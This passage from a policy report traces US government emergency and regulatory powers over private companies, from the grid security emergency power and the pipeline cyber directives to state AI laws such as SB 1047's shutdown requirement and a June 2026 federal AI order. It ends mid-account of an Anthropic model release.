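The electricity industry was the exception. In Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which became law on December 4, 2015, Congress gave the government emergency powers over private companies that resembled those in the 2010 bill. The U.S. Code sets out how the power works:

1. The president finds in writing that there is a grid security emergency. This means that a cyber attack, electromagnetic pulse, solar storm or physical attack is seriously disrupting the most important parts of the grid, or is about to. The president must promptly notify the relevant committees of Congress and justify the decision.
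2. The Secretary of Energy consults the industry, other agencies and the governments of Canada and Mexico, as far as time allows.
3. The secretary orders whatever emergency measures he or she judges necessary. An order can go to any owner, user or operator of critical parts of the high-voltage grid, or of the lines that supply designated defense sites.
4. The order expires after 15 days at most. The secretary can reissue it for another 15 days, but only if the president confirms in writing that the emergency continues or that the measure is still necessary.

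The act does not list the measures an order can require. An order might require a company to disconnect a control room from outside networks, start up spare power plants, or cut supply to some customers to keep a military base running. A company that has to break another federal electricity rule to obey the order is not in violation unless it acted with gross negligence. If a company cannot recover its costs through its prices, federal regulators must create a way for it to recover them. Defense sites pay the extra cost of measures taken to protect their own supply.

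The power reaches far fewer companies than the 2010 bill would have, but some of its limits are looser.

| | S. 3480, June 2010 committee text | Section 215A, December 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can receive orders | Owners of listed systems in any industry | Electricity companies and others that own, use or run critical parts of the grid, and the bodies that enforce its standards |
| Limit on what an order can require | The least disruptive means feasible | Whatever the secretary judges necessary |
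| Length | 30 days at a time | 15 days at a time |
| Role of Congress | Must vote to extend measures past 120 days | Receives notice, but never has to vote |

A president could in theory renew a grid emergency every 15 days for years. The emergency measures are as undefined as those that civil-liberties groups objected to in 2010.

The Energy Department had 180 days to write procedures for using the power, but took more than two years. It published the final rule in January 2018 (Federal Register, 2018). Trade associations and companies had asked for assurances that they would be consulted, and the department expanded the list of bodies it intended to consult. It refused a request that an industry council vet every order first, because it wanted flexibility in responding to any kind of grid emergency. Under the rule, a company that considers an order unclear or technically impossible should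 ask for clarification immediately. The department declined to settle questions about its enforcement powers in the rule, so the penalty for refusing an order was less clear than the duty to obey it.

### Why the grid power passed

The idea was older than the "kill switch" dispute. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Grid Cyber Security Act* (2011), a report on one of the earlier bills, traces it to a draft the committee considered in May 2009. The House passed a grid security bill on June 9, 2010, the day before Lieberman, Collins and Carper introduced S. 3480. It did so by voice vote, which it uses for measures that few members oppose. The Senate energy committee replaced the House text with its own, but the full Senate never took up the bill. In May 2011 the committee approved another version, S. 1342, also by voice vote. That bill would have let the energy secretary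 issue emergency orders for up to 90 days, or longer after hearing objections, without requiring a declaration by the president.

The committee argued that the standards process was too slow for an attack, which might require action within hours. The industry had worked on its first mandatory cyber standards for about three years before submitting them, and regulators took well over another year to approve them. The military also bought nearly 99% of the electricity for its bases from commercial suppliers, which gave members who were wary of regulation a defense reason to support the bill.

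Several features made this power easier to accept than the one in S. 3480. It covered an industry that already had mandatory standards and a federal regulator. The act gave companies a way to recover their costs, which matters greatly to utilities whose prices are regulated. An order to a power company also does not directly restrict what anyone says online, so the power did not raise the free-speech objection that had made the 2010 bill notorious. The 2011 emergency clause had covered only cyber threats, but the 2015 act, passed after gunmen disabled 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California, in April 2013, also covered physical attacks.

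These advantages can't fully explain why Section 215A passed, since a similar measure had passed the House easily in 2010 and then died in the Senate. The difference in 2015 was probably that Congress put the section into the Fixing America's Surface Transportation Act, a five-year highway funding law that the Senate passed by 83 votes to 16. Senators who cared about roads had little reason to hold up the bill over a few pages on the grid. The information-sharing act became law two weeks later as part of a spending bill. S. 3414, by contrast, had reached the Senate as a separate bill and attracted amendments about border fences and health care.

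### Whether any president has used it

There is no public record of a president declaring a grid security emergency. A declaration would be hard to keep secret, because Congress must receive notice and orders would go to companies across the affected region.

Presidents have used other laws to protect the grid. On August 26, 2026, Trump declared a national emergency over foreign-made grid equipment and barred certain purchases from countries including China. He relied on two general emergency statutes, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the National Emergencies Act, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *President Declares National Emergency to Secure U.S. Bulk‑Power System* (2026). The order revived an approach from his first term, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Section 215A would have been a poor fit because a risky transformer may stay in service for decades,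 while the section requires an attack or solar storm that is under way or imminent, and its orders last 15 days.

The Energy Department has also used an older part of the same statute, Section 202(c), which lets it order temporary connections and generation during a war, a power shortage or an emergency from "other causes". The department's regulations describe such emergencies as short, but the department has used the power in situations of varying length, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*. In 2025 it ordered the Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, although state and federal regulators had already found that the grid did not need it. *The President and the Power Grid*, an essay in the Michigan Law Review, calls that order unprecedented in several ways.

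The comparison suggests that precise wording matters more than the number of companies a power covers. Both sections apply to electricity, but officials have stretched the one that defines an emergency loosely and have not used Section 215A, which requires an attack or solar storm, a written finding by the president and a new finding every 15 days. This is only weak evidence that the wording restrains officials, because the United States has not had an attack on its grid serious enough to test Section 215A.

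### Two bills to cut back Section 706

None of these laws changed Section 706, which still let the president close wire facilities after proclaiming a threat of war. The section returned to public attention in 2020, when Trump threatened to "close down" social media companies. Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat*, a commentary published before that year's election, warned that he might use the section to interfere with the vote or its aftermath. It left out the requirement for a war or threat of war, which made the power over wired networks sound easier to use than it is.

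In August 2020 Trump used a different emergency law to ban two Chinese-owned apps, TikTok and WeChat. The digital-rights group Access Now argued that a president who would ban apps on so little public evidence might also shut down the internet, and called for the repeal of the emergency powers in Section 706. Federal judges blocked much of both bans that September. But the TikTok ruling relied on an exception for personal communications and information in the law Trump had used, and Section 706 has no such exception.

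On September 22, 2020, Senators Rand Paul, a Republican, and Ron Wyden and Gary Peters, both Democrats, introduced the one-page *Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act of 2020* (U.S. Senate, 2020). Representatives Tulsi Gabbard and Thomas Massie led the House version, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The Senate bill would have deleted the radio and wire clauses and the compensation and other provisions attached to them. The president would have lost the power to close or take over a carrier, and a mobile company would have had less to fear from refusing a shutdown request under Standard Operating Procedure 303.

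The bill would have kept the clause that lets the president put defense messages first during a war, so it would not have affected a president who used that clause to slow some services by favoring others. It also offered no replacement for emergencies in which closing a network might be justified, such as an attack spreading through a carrier's own equipment.

A month later, Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, and Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, took a different approach. Their *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act of 2020* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2020) would have kept all four powers in Section 706 but made them much harder to use. The Office of Rep. Eshoo accepted that a president might conceivably need them one day. The bill would have required an order to be necessary to counter an imminent and specific threat to life or national security, narrowly tailored,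 and the least restrictive way of achieving its purpose. Civil-liberties groups had asked for almost the same test for S. 3480 ten years earlier.

The bill would also have required the president to notify the leaders of both parties in Congress and senior officials, including every member of the FCC, within 12 hours of issuing an order. Without that notice, the order would have lapsed. Otherwise, it would have ended 48 hours after the notice unless Congress voted to extend it, so an order issued at noon on a Monday would normally have ended by about midnight on Wednesday. An extension would have needed the votes of three-fifths of each chamber, including at least a quarter of the members of the smaller party.

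Under Section 706, Congress has to act to end a wire order early. The Eshoo bill would have reversed this by making the order end by itself, so a president could not have kept it in force by vetoing a resolution against it.

The bill would also have required the government to compensate both customers and carriers. A shop that could not take card payments during a shutdown could have claimed losses that it would have had to absorb under S. 3480.

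Under the three-fifths rule, 41 senators could have ended an order that most of Congress supported, even during a real attack. Members would also have had to vote within two days, possibly while communications were failing. If a chamber was away and could not reconvene in time, the four party leaders could have extended the deadline by unanimous agreement.

Neither bill got past committee referral. LegiScan's *Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act of 2020* (2020) shows no action on the Senate bill after it went to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. The House sent the Eshoo bill to two committees on October 23, eleven days before the presidential election, and it expired when that Congress ended in January 2021.

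Lack of time alone would probably have stopped the bills. Even with more time, Trump would have had to sign away his own power, or two-thirds of each chamber would have had to override his veto. Brookings had called the chance that a divided Congress would act "infinitesimal". None of the sponsors chaired a committee that received the bills, and no president had used Section 706 against the internet, so the sponsors had no American shutdown to cite. The fear that had prompted the bills became less urgent once Trump lost the election.

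## Mandatory cyber rules from 2021 to 2026, and whether they amount to command

Four months after the bills to cut back Section 706 expired, the federal government began giving private companies binding instructions about their computers. Its authority came from the Aviation and Transportation Security Act, which Congress passed two months after the September 11 attacks, not from Section 706 or a new law.

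### The pipeline directives

On May 7, 2021, a criminal gang called DarkSide locked business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline because it feared the intruders would reach its controls, and it paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. The pipeline restarted on May 12, but by then anxious drivers had emptied many gas stations across the Southeast.

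The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), best known for screening airline passengers, also oversees pipeline security. Congress authorized it to regulate pipelines in 2007, but it relied on voluntary guidelines until the Colonial attack, according to *Department of Homeland Security Unveils New Cybersecurity Measures for Critical Pipelines*, a briefing by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth.

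The 2001 act let TSA change its approach within weeks. If the agency's head decides that a directive "must be issued immediately" to protect transport, he can skip public comment, cost-benefit analysis and the homeland security secretary's approval. The directive expires after 90 days unless the Transportation Security Oversight Board ratifies it. The Department of Homeland Security's *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021) lists the board's members as cabinet secretaries, the attorney general, the director of national intelligence and a White House official. All of them work for the president, and Congress has no vote on ratification.

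The first directive took effect on May 28, three weeks after the attack. TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01* (2021) applied to operators that the agency had told were critical, about 100 in all. They had to:

- report cyber incidents within 12 hours to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that had handled the SolarWinds intrusion
- name a coordinator, a US citizen eligible for a security clearance, whom officials could reach at any hour
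- compare their practices with TSA's guidelines and, within 30 days, report the gaps and a timetable for closing them

An operator that found malicious software on an office laptop had to report it within 12 hours, even if the software had never touched the pipeline, because the directive counted any malicious software on the operator's systems as an incident. Almost everything in the directive concerned information, so it was a reporting duty.

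TSA's second directive, issued on July 19, went much further. It required operators to install specified protections, write a plan for limiting disruption during an attack, and have an outside firm review the design of their systems every year. The oversight board agreed unanimously that it should stand. The directive is the clearest case since 2003 of the government telling a group of American companies how to protect their computers, at short notice and with a penalty for refusing.

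Companies objected to both the process and the content. TSA sent the text to operators but kept it from the public, which hindered cooperation within the industry and scrutiny from outside, according to *TSA Revises Cybersecurity Requirements for "Critical" Pipelines and LNG Facilities* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2022). Trade associations said the agency had not consulted operators enough and that uniform measures could disrupt systems that differ between companies. Robert Lee, chief executive of the infrastructure security firm Dragos, told Politico that TSA "has screwed this up", according to The Record's *TSA to change cybersecurity rules for pipelines following industry criticism*.

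The technical objection was that a wrong move on a running system can do harm, as Exelon's Steven Naumann had argued about the 2010 bill. The evidence is mixed. TSA received more than 380 requests to use alternative measures, nearly four for each operator, which suggests the rules were a poor fit. But the Congressional Research Service (2022) also reported that no operator had notified TSA of a disruption caused by the directive. The requests may partly explain this, if they spared companies the riskiest measures.

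TSA relented within a year. In May 2022 it lengthened the reporting deadline from 12 hours to 24. On July 21 TSA (2022) announced a rewritten second directive that replaced most of the fixed measures, such as a date by which every password must change, with performance requirements. Under the rewritten version, an operator must identify its critical systems, separate them from its other networks, control who can reach them and watch for intruders, but it chooses how. Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025) summarizes the version that took effect in May 2025, which kept these requirements. The operator puts its choices into a plan, which it must follow once TSA approves it.

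TSA estimates that 100 operators a year will spend 80,231 hours on the plans and records it requires, according to PolicyRisk, a regulatory tracking service. That is about 800 hours each, or 20 weeks of full-time work for one person. Violations can bring fines of up to $11,904 a day, according to IBM's security blog. A full year at that rate would cost about $4.3 million, close to what Colonial paid its attackers. There is no public record of a fine.

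TSA therefore exercised command authority through the second directive for one year. The rewritten version is still legally an emergency directive, but in substance it is a performance requirement. TSA can still return to fixed measures without consulting anyone first.

TSA also used its emergency powers to issue directives to railways in 2021 and 2022 and to amend the security programmes of airports and airlines in March 2023. The oversight board then recommended treating the threat to aviation as an emergency. According to TSA testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2024), the board had received an intelligence briefing on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that hides in networks by using their own administration tools. The aviation rules were performance requirements from the start, apparently because TSA had learned from its experience with pipelines.

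The pipeline emergency has become permanent in practice. TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024) renewed the second directive for another year in July 2024, and that November the agency proposed an ordinary rule to replace the directives. CyberScoop's *TSA extends cyber requirements for pipeline owners* reported that the board ratified extensions of both series before Joe Biden left office. The Trump administration, which had promised to cut regulation, issued the May 2025 version.

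### The duty to report attacks

Congress responded to SolarWinds and Colonial with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Biden signed on March 15, 2022. Like the information-sharing act of 2015, it passed as part of a large spending law. A covered organization must report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

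The act sets no fine for missing these deadlines. If CISA suspects that a company has hidden an attack, it can ask the company for the facts. If it gets no adequate answer within 72 hours, it can issue a subpoena. If the company ignores the subpoena, CISA can refer the matter to the Justice Department, and a judge can then order the company to answer and punish it for contempt if it doesn't. Federal contractors also risk losing government work.

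In return, the government can't release companies' reports under public-records law or use them as evidence in enforcement actions. These protections don't cover answers that CISA has to subpoena, which gives companies a reason to report on time.

Emil Sayegh, head of the compliance firm CyberSheath, said the act would make CISA "a meaningful enforcement authority", according to Poireault (2026), in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*. That authority would cover only demands for information. CISA could compel a hospital to report that attackers had entered its network, but could not order it to disconnect any machines.

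CISA's draft would apply the duty to every organization in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors that is above the government's small-business threshold, and to some smaller ones, such as hospitals. Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks put the total at about 316,000 organizations. The largest group is 72,000 defense contractors, who already have to report attacks to the Pentagon.

Congress left the detailed rule to CISA, and the reporting duty cannot start without it. The act gave CISA two years to propose a rule and another 18 months to finish it, according to the law firm Wiley's notice *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA published its proposal in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule. A lapse in the department's funding delayed further meetings with industry in the spring of 2026, according to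 Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). CISA held the meetings in June. They offered some insight into how the final rule might change, according to *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026).

Most of the pressure has been to shrink the rule, with many comments asking for a narrower scope and a closer fit with other reporting rules. In September the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). CISA sent the final rule to the White House on October 1, and it was still there on November 10, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). By then, more than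 four and a half years after Biden signed the act, it had not yet required any company to report anything.

Other reporting duties took effect sooner. Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission has required listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. Companies write these disclosures for shareholders, so they give CISA little it could use to stop an attack in progress. The Record reported that Cairncross named this rule, too, as one that needed to be more practical for industry.

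### The 2023 strategy and the water systems

The Biden administration made its general case for regulation in the National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2, 2023. It said voluntary standards had brought some improvements, but the results were uneven and inadequate. It argued that this was because companies that spent little on security could undercut those that spent more, and customers often bore the cost of an attack. The administration therefore aimed to shift the burden of security from households and small businesses to the companies best able to carry it.

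The 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed performance requirements for critical infrastructure, built on existing standards such as the NIST framework. Agencies would set them under existing laws, and the administration would ask Congress to fill gaps in the agencies' authority. The strategy also called for legislation making software companies liable for insecure products. Congress did neither, so agencies had to rely on the statutes they already had.

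The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to impose cybersecurity requirements on water systems on March 3, the day after the strategy appeared. Under the Safe Drinking Water Act of 1974, states regularly inspect public water systems and can require repairs. EPA told the states in a memorandum that these inspections had to cover the security of the computers that control pumps and treatment, and that states had to make utilities correct serious weaknesses. EPA presented this as an interpretation of existing rules, so it did not hold a public rulemaking.

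Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued in April, and two water utility associations joined them. They argued that EPA had created a new obligation without following the required procedure and without authority from Congress. A federal appeals court suspended the memo in July, and EPA withdrew it in October.

TSA had also skipped public comment, but its statute expressly allowed that in an emergency, while EPA had no comparable clause. TSA dealt with about 100 large operators. The United States has around 150,000 public water systems, many of them small and run by towns, and EPA needed the states to carry out its policy. States that object to a federal rule have the lawyers and the motive to challenge it in court.

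In November 2023, six weeks after EPA withdrew its memo, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. It was one of many devices of the same make that utilities had left exposed online, often with the factory password. Staff switched to manual operation, and the water supply was not affected. EPA had wanted inspectors to find this kind of basic failure, but the memo might not have prevented the attack, because states inspect most systems only every three to five years and an inspector might not have reached Aliquippa in time.

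### Fewer rules and fewer staff

Donald Trump's second administration rejected the argument for more regulation. The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), published on March 6, said cyber defense should not become a "costly checklist" and promised to streamline the rules. It also dropped a Biden proposal to make cloud companies verify their customers' identities, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026).

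The Trump administration's cyber strategy offers companies incentives to find and disrupt the networks of foreign attackers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) compares this to the old debate over "hacking back", which has not settled who would choose the targets or who would be liable for mistakes. The White House did not release the promised action plan with the strategy, so it is hard to tell which rules officials meant to cut. The main cyber rules the administration inherited have so far survived, with TSA's directives continuing and the reporting rule late but still in progress.

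CISA would receive the reports. Nearly 1,000 people, almost a third of the agency, had left or been fired since Trump returned to office, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the agency was preparing to bring in about 250 people to rebuild its core teams. Even if all of them arrive, they will replace only about a quarter of those who left, shortly before CISA may have to start reading reports from hundreds of thousands of organizations.

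The voluntary side of the system has also weakened. The information-sharing act of 2015 has depended on short extensions since it lapsed in September 2025, and the latest was due to end on December 11, 2026. On November 1, thirty-five business groups asked for a ten-year renewal in the annual defense bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Only the House version of that bill contains one.

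The main obstacle to a long renewal is Senator Rand Paul, who tried to repeal the president's emergency powers over communications in 2020. He now chairs the Senate homeland security committee, which Lieberman led in 2010. Paul will accept a long renewal only with an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, sponsored the 2020 repeal bill with Paul and now blames him for the stalemate.

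Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that exchange warnings, has not seen "too much change" in sharing so far, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new companies from joining. This is one well-placed person's impression, since nobody counts the warnings companies decide not to send.

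### Orders against foreign-owned companies

The government has been much more willing to give orders to companies with owners in a rival country. In October 2021 the FCC revoked the licence of China Telecom's American subsidiary and gave it 60 days to stop domestic and international service. The FCC found that the Chinese government could use the company to spy on or disrupt American communications. It also revoked the licences of China Unicom and two smaller carriers in early 2022, and a federal appeals court upheld the China Telecom decision that December. Opponents of the 2010 bill had feared that the government would order carriers to stop operating, but these orders used the ordinary licensing power in the Communications Act and caused little protest.

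A second power came from trade law. On May 15, 2019, Trump signed Executive Order 13873, which let the Commerce Department block dealings in communications technology that it linked to a foreign adversary and considered an undue security risk. The order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, under which deliberate violations can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

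The department first used the order to ban a company's products in June 2024, when it banned those of the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. Antivirus software can read almost every file on a computer, and officials argued that Moscow could force the company to misuse that access. Kaspersky denied any wrongdoing and said the decision rested on theoretical concerns. It had to stop selling to new American customers on July 20 and stop sending updates on September 29. Customers could legally keep the product, but antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. Kaspersky closed its American business.

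After a court blocked Trump's 2020 ban on TikTok, Congress passed a separate law in 2024 as part of an aid package for Ukraine and Israel. The new law left out the exception that the court had relied on to block the ban. It gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, until January 19, 2025 to sell the app. If ByteDance did not sell, app stores could not distribute or update TikTok after that date, and hosting companies could not provide servers for it.

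The penalty was $5,000 for each user who gained access through the violation, so a company with 170 million American users could in theory owe $850 billion. Section 706 caps a company's fine at $5,000 in total.

The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law on January 17, finding that the government's concern about Chinese access to users' data justified it. The outgoing Biden administration said it would leave enforcement to Trump, who was due to take office three days later. TikTok said this did not reassure its service providers, and it went offline on the evening of January 18, before the ban took effect. No official had ordered the shutdown or imposed a fine. The app returned about half a day later, after Trump promised an order delaying enforcement.

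On his first day in office, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the TikTok law for 75 days, then extended the delay several times. The law allowed a single 90-day extension, and only if a sale was under way. In January 2026 ByteDance moved the American app into a joint venture in which it kept just under 20%. The episode shows that a ban backed by ruinous penalties can work before anyone enforces it, and that a president can suspend one by promising not to enforce it, provided the companies believe him.

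The Supreme Court's tariff ruling of February 2026 probably does not weaken the Kaspersky precedent, because the 1977 act mentions blocking transactions but not tariffs. The Commerce Department used a different part of trade law, export controls, against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

### Testing the move from voluntary standards to command

In the simplest account of these years, the government asked companies to improve their security until about 2020 and has since ordered them to. In a rival account, Congress never chose command as a general policy, and command grew one industry at a time, wherever an old statute happened to allow it. In a third, mainly the duty to report grew, while command stayed rare.

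The table ranks the main instruments since 2003 from lightest to heaviest by what each required, regardless of its legal title. It leaves out rules on customers' personal data. If policy had moved steadily from requests to orders, the dates would get later towards the bottom.

| Instrument | Level | Who is bound | Trigger | Penalty | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace, 2003 | Voluntary standard | No company | None | None | Set the pattern of partnership with industry |
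| Standard Operating Procedure 303, 2006 | Voluntary request | No company; officials ask mobile carriers | Threat such as a bomb set off by phone | None stated | Unclear, because most of the text is secret |
| NIST framework, 2014 | Voluntary standard | Federal agencies, since 2017 | None | None for companies | Many users, but few sectors measure adoption |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, 2015 | Information sharing | No company | None | None | Expired in 2025; short renewals since |
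| First pipeline directive, May 2021 | Reporting duty | About 100 operators | Cyber incident | Up to $11,904 a day | In use since 2021; no known fine |
| Incident-reporting law, 2022 | Reporting duty | About 316,000 organizations | Serious incident or ransom payment | Subpoena, then contempt of court | Rule still pending in November 2026 |
| Stock-market disclosure rule, 2023 | Reporting duty | Listed companies | Material incident | Enforcement action by the regulator | In use since December 2023 |
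| Chemical plant standards, 2007 | Performance requirement | High-risk plants | Holding dangerous chemicals | Daily fines, then closure | Congress let the programme lapse in July 2023 |
| Electric grid standards, 2008 | Performance requirement | Companies on the high-voltage grid | Always apply | About $1 million a day or more | $10 million penalty in 2019 |
| Rewritten pipeline directive, 2022, and similar rail and aviation rules | Performance requirement | Operators that TSA selects | Emergency finding by TSA | Daily fines | In use; no known fine |
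| Water memo, 2023 | Performance requirement | States and public water systems | Routine inspection | State enforcement | Suspended, then withdrawn, within eight months |
| Rules for contractors with sensitive federal data | Performance requirement and reporting duty | Federal contractors | Holding the data, or a breach | Depends on the contract | Not final in October 2026 |
| Directives to agencies, 2014 and 2015 | Directive, but within government | Civilian agencies | Threat to their systems | No fine | SolarWinds, 2020 |
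| Second pipeline directive, July 2021 | Directive to a sector | About 100 operators | Emergency finding by TSA | Up to $11,904 a day | In use for one year, then rewritten |
| Ban on foreign grid equipment, 2026 | Directive to a sector | Buyers of the equipment | Declared national emergency | Fines and prison | Bars some purchases |
| Grid security emergency, 2015 | Emergency order | Grid companies | Attack or solar storm, and a presidential finding | Unclear | None on public record |
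| Supply-chain order, 2019 | Order to a named company | Firms with ties to foreign adversaries | Undue security risk | Fines and prison | Kaspersky, 2024 |
| FCC licence revocations, 2021 and 2022 | Order to a named company | Chinese-owned carriers | Security finding | Fines | Four carriers |
| TikTok law, 2024 | Order concerning a named service | App stores and hosting companies | Missed deadline for a sale | $5,000 per user | Offline for half a day in 2025, then unenforced |

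The rules for federal contractors would require them to report breaches within 72 hours and comply with NIST standards, according to Starks (2026) in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line*.

Six of these instruments let the government command private companies, and five of the six date from 2019 or later. The simple account is therefore right about the timing but wrong about who received the orders. Four of the six concern foreign owners or suppliers. The other two, the grid power and the second pipeline directive, let officials tell an American company how to protect its own systems. No president has publicly used the grid power, and TSA replaced the directive's fixed measures after a year. Binding rules also began well before 2021, since the standards for chemical plants and the grid are older than the NIST framework.

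Old statutes made most of these orders possible. TSA relied on a law from 2001, the FCC on one from 1934, and the supply-chain order and the equipment ban on one from 1977. EPA's failure fits this explanation too, because its old statute did not give it enough authority. But Congress wrote the grid power and the TikTok law for their specific purposes, and trade law reaches companies in any industry, so "sector by sector" describes only part of the pattern.

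The evidence best supports the account that, for American companies' own security, reporting requirements grew and command stayed rare. But performance requirements also grew in pipelines, rail and aviation. And reporting grew less than it appears, because the duty meant for 316,000 organizations was not yet in force, while the duties in force covered transport operators and listed companies.

This result depends partly on how the instruments are classified. If every TSA directive counted as command because of its legal form, command over pipelines would have lasted since 2021 and spread to two more industries, and the simple account would look much stronger. Content is the better test because the dispute since 2009 has been about officials deciding what a company must do to its network. But a pipeline operator that needs TSA's approval for its plan might reasonably feel it is taking orders.

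The table also includes only what is public. TSA kept its second directive from the public for months, and orders to phone companies under Standard Operating Procedure 303 could leave little trace. An unused power may still affect behavior, as TikTok's half-day blackout showed, and private pressure from officials would not appear in the table. The rows differ in scale, since one covers 100 pipeline operators and another covers an app with 170 million users.

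It is hardest to judge what a president would do in a long cyber emergency, because none has occurred. Colonial's pipeline was down for five days, and the company restarted it without being told to. If an attack cut power to several states for a month, the president could invoke the grid power on the first day and try Section 706 on the second, and nothing in the record since 2003 rules that out.

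## Government power over AI models before any shutdown law, 2023 to June 2026

At first, no one could make AI companies follow good practice, just as no one could make the owners of power stations and banks do so in 2013. On July 21, 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to test new models for dangerous abilities before release, to share what they learned about risks, and to protect their model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model and that anyone with enough computers can use to run it. Eight more companies joined that September. Officials could not block the release of a model if its company broke these commitments.

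On October 30, 2023, Joe Biden issued an executive order requiring any company training a model with more than 10^26 calculations to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the model's weights and the results of its safety tests. No known model had used that many calculations at the time. Biden based the requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct industry for national defense and collect information about it. The order gave officials no power to stop a release.

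Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, this ended a system for collecting the kind of test results that would have been useful in June 2026. Federal testing continued by agreement with the companies. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has about 30 staff. According to Rasser, it has carried out more than 40 evaluations and has testing agreements with five developers.

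### California's shutdown clause

The first serious attempt to write a shutdown into AI law was SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that California's legislature passed in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million to train. The bill required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training, which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under their control. It also required companies that rented out large computing clusters to be able to cut off a customer in the same way.

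The words "under its control" came from a dispute over open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Their developers objected that they could not switch off copies on other people's computers. Wiener amended the bill to exclude those copies, so the clause applied only to models that the developer still ran itself. Developers also had to consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure that depended on the model.

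SB 1047 would have required companies to be able to shut down their AI models, but it did not let officials order a shutdown themselves. The state attorney general could have sued a developer and asked a judge for an injunction, so any compulsory shutdown would have needed a court order.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected mainly to the threshold, arguing that a rule based on size and cost would miss smaller models used in dangerous settings and might give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, and New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act.

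| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut a model down | Required before training | Not required | Not required |
| Safety plan | Required, including the conditions for a shutdown | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Much the same as California |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours |
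| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, more for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | Never | January 2026 | 2027 |

The later laws kept the 10^26 threshold, the safety plans and the incident reports, but dropped the shutdown clause. A company may describe in its plan how it would withdraw a dangerous model, but neither state requires it to have that ability. New York's legislature first voted to forbid the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final text, which the governor negotiated, left out that ban. Illinois passed a bill with incident reporting in May 2026, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). The states settled on disclosure and reporting, as Congress had for cyber attacks.

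### The federal invitation of June 2, 2026

By spring 2026 the Trump administration was reconsidering its opposition to AI rules, largely because new models had become very good at finding weaknesses in software. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said in May that the White House was studying a security review of models before release, which he compared to the approval of new drugs.

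The order Trump signed on June 2 was much weaker than that. It invited developers of the most advanced models to let federal agencies examine them for up to 30 days before release, and it expressly ruled out licensing or preclearance. It also told agencies to design tests to decide which models qualified. When the law firm HSF Kramer reviewed the scheme later that month, the government had not yet published its procedures or definitions.

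Trump's order invited companies to submit products for inspection, but they could decline without breaking any rule. This went further than the 2014 NIST framework, under which no official checked anything. Ten days after Trump signed the order, his commerce secretary ordered a company to restrict two models that were already in use.

### From release to withdrawal in three days

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organizations that defend computer networks. US and British officials helped test Fable's safeguards before the release. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had approved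 the release.

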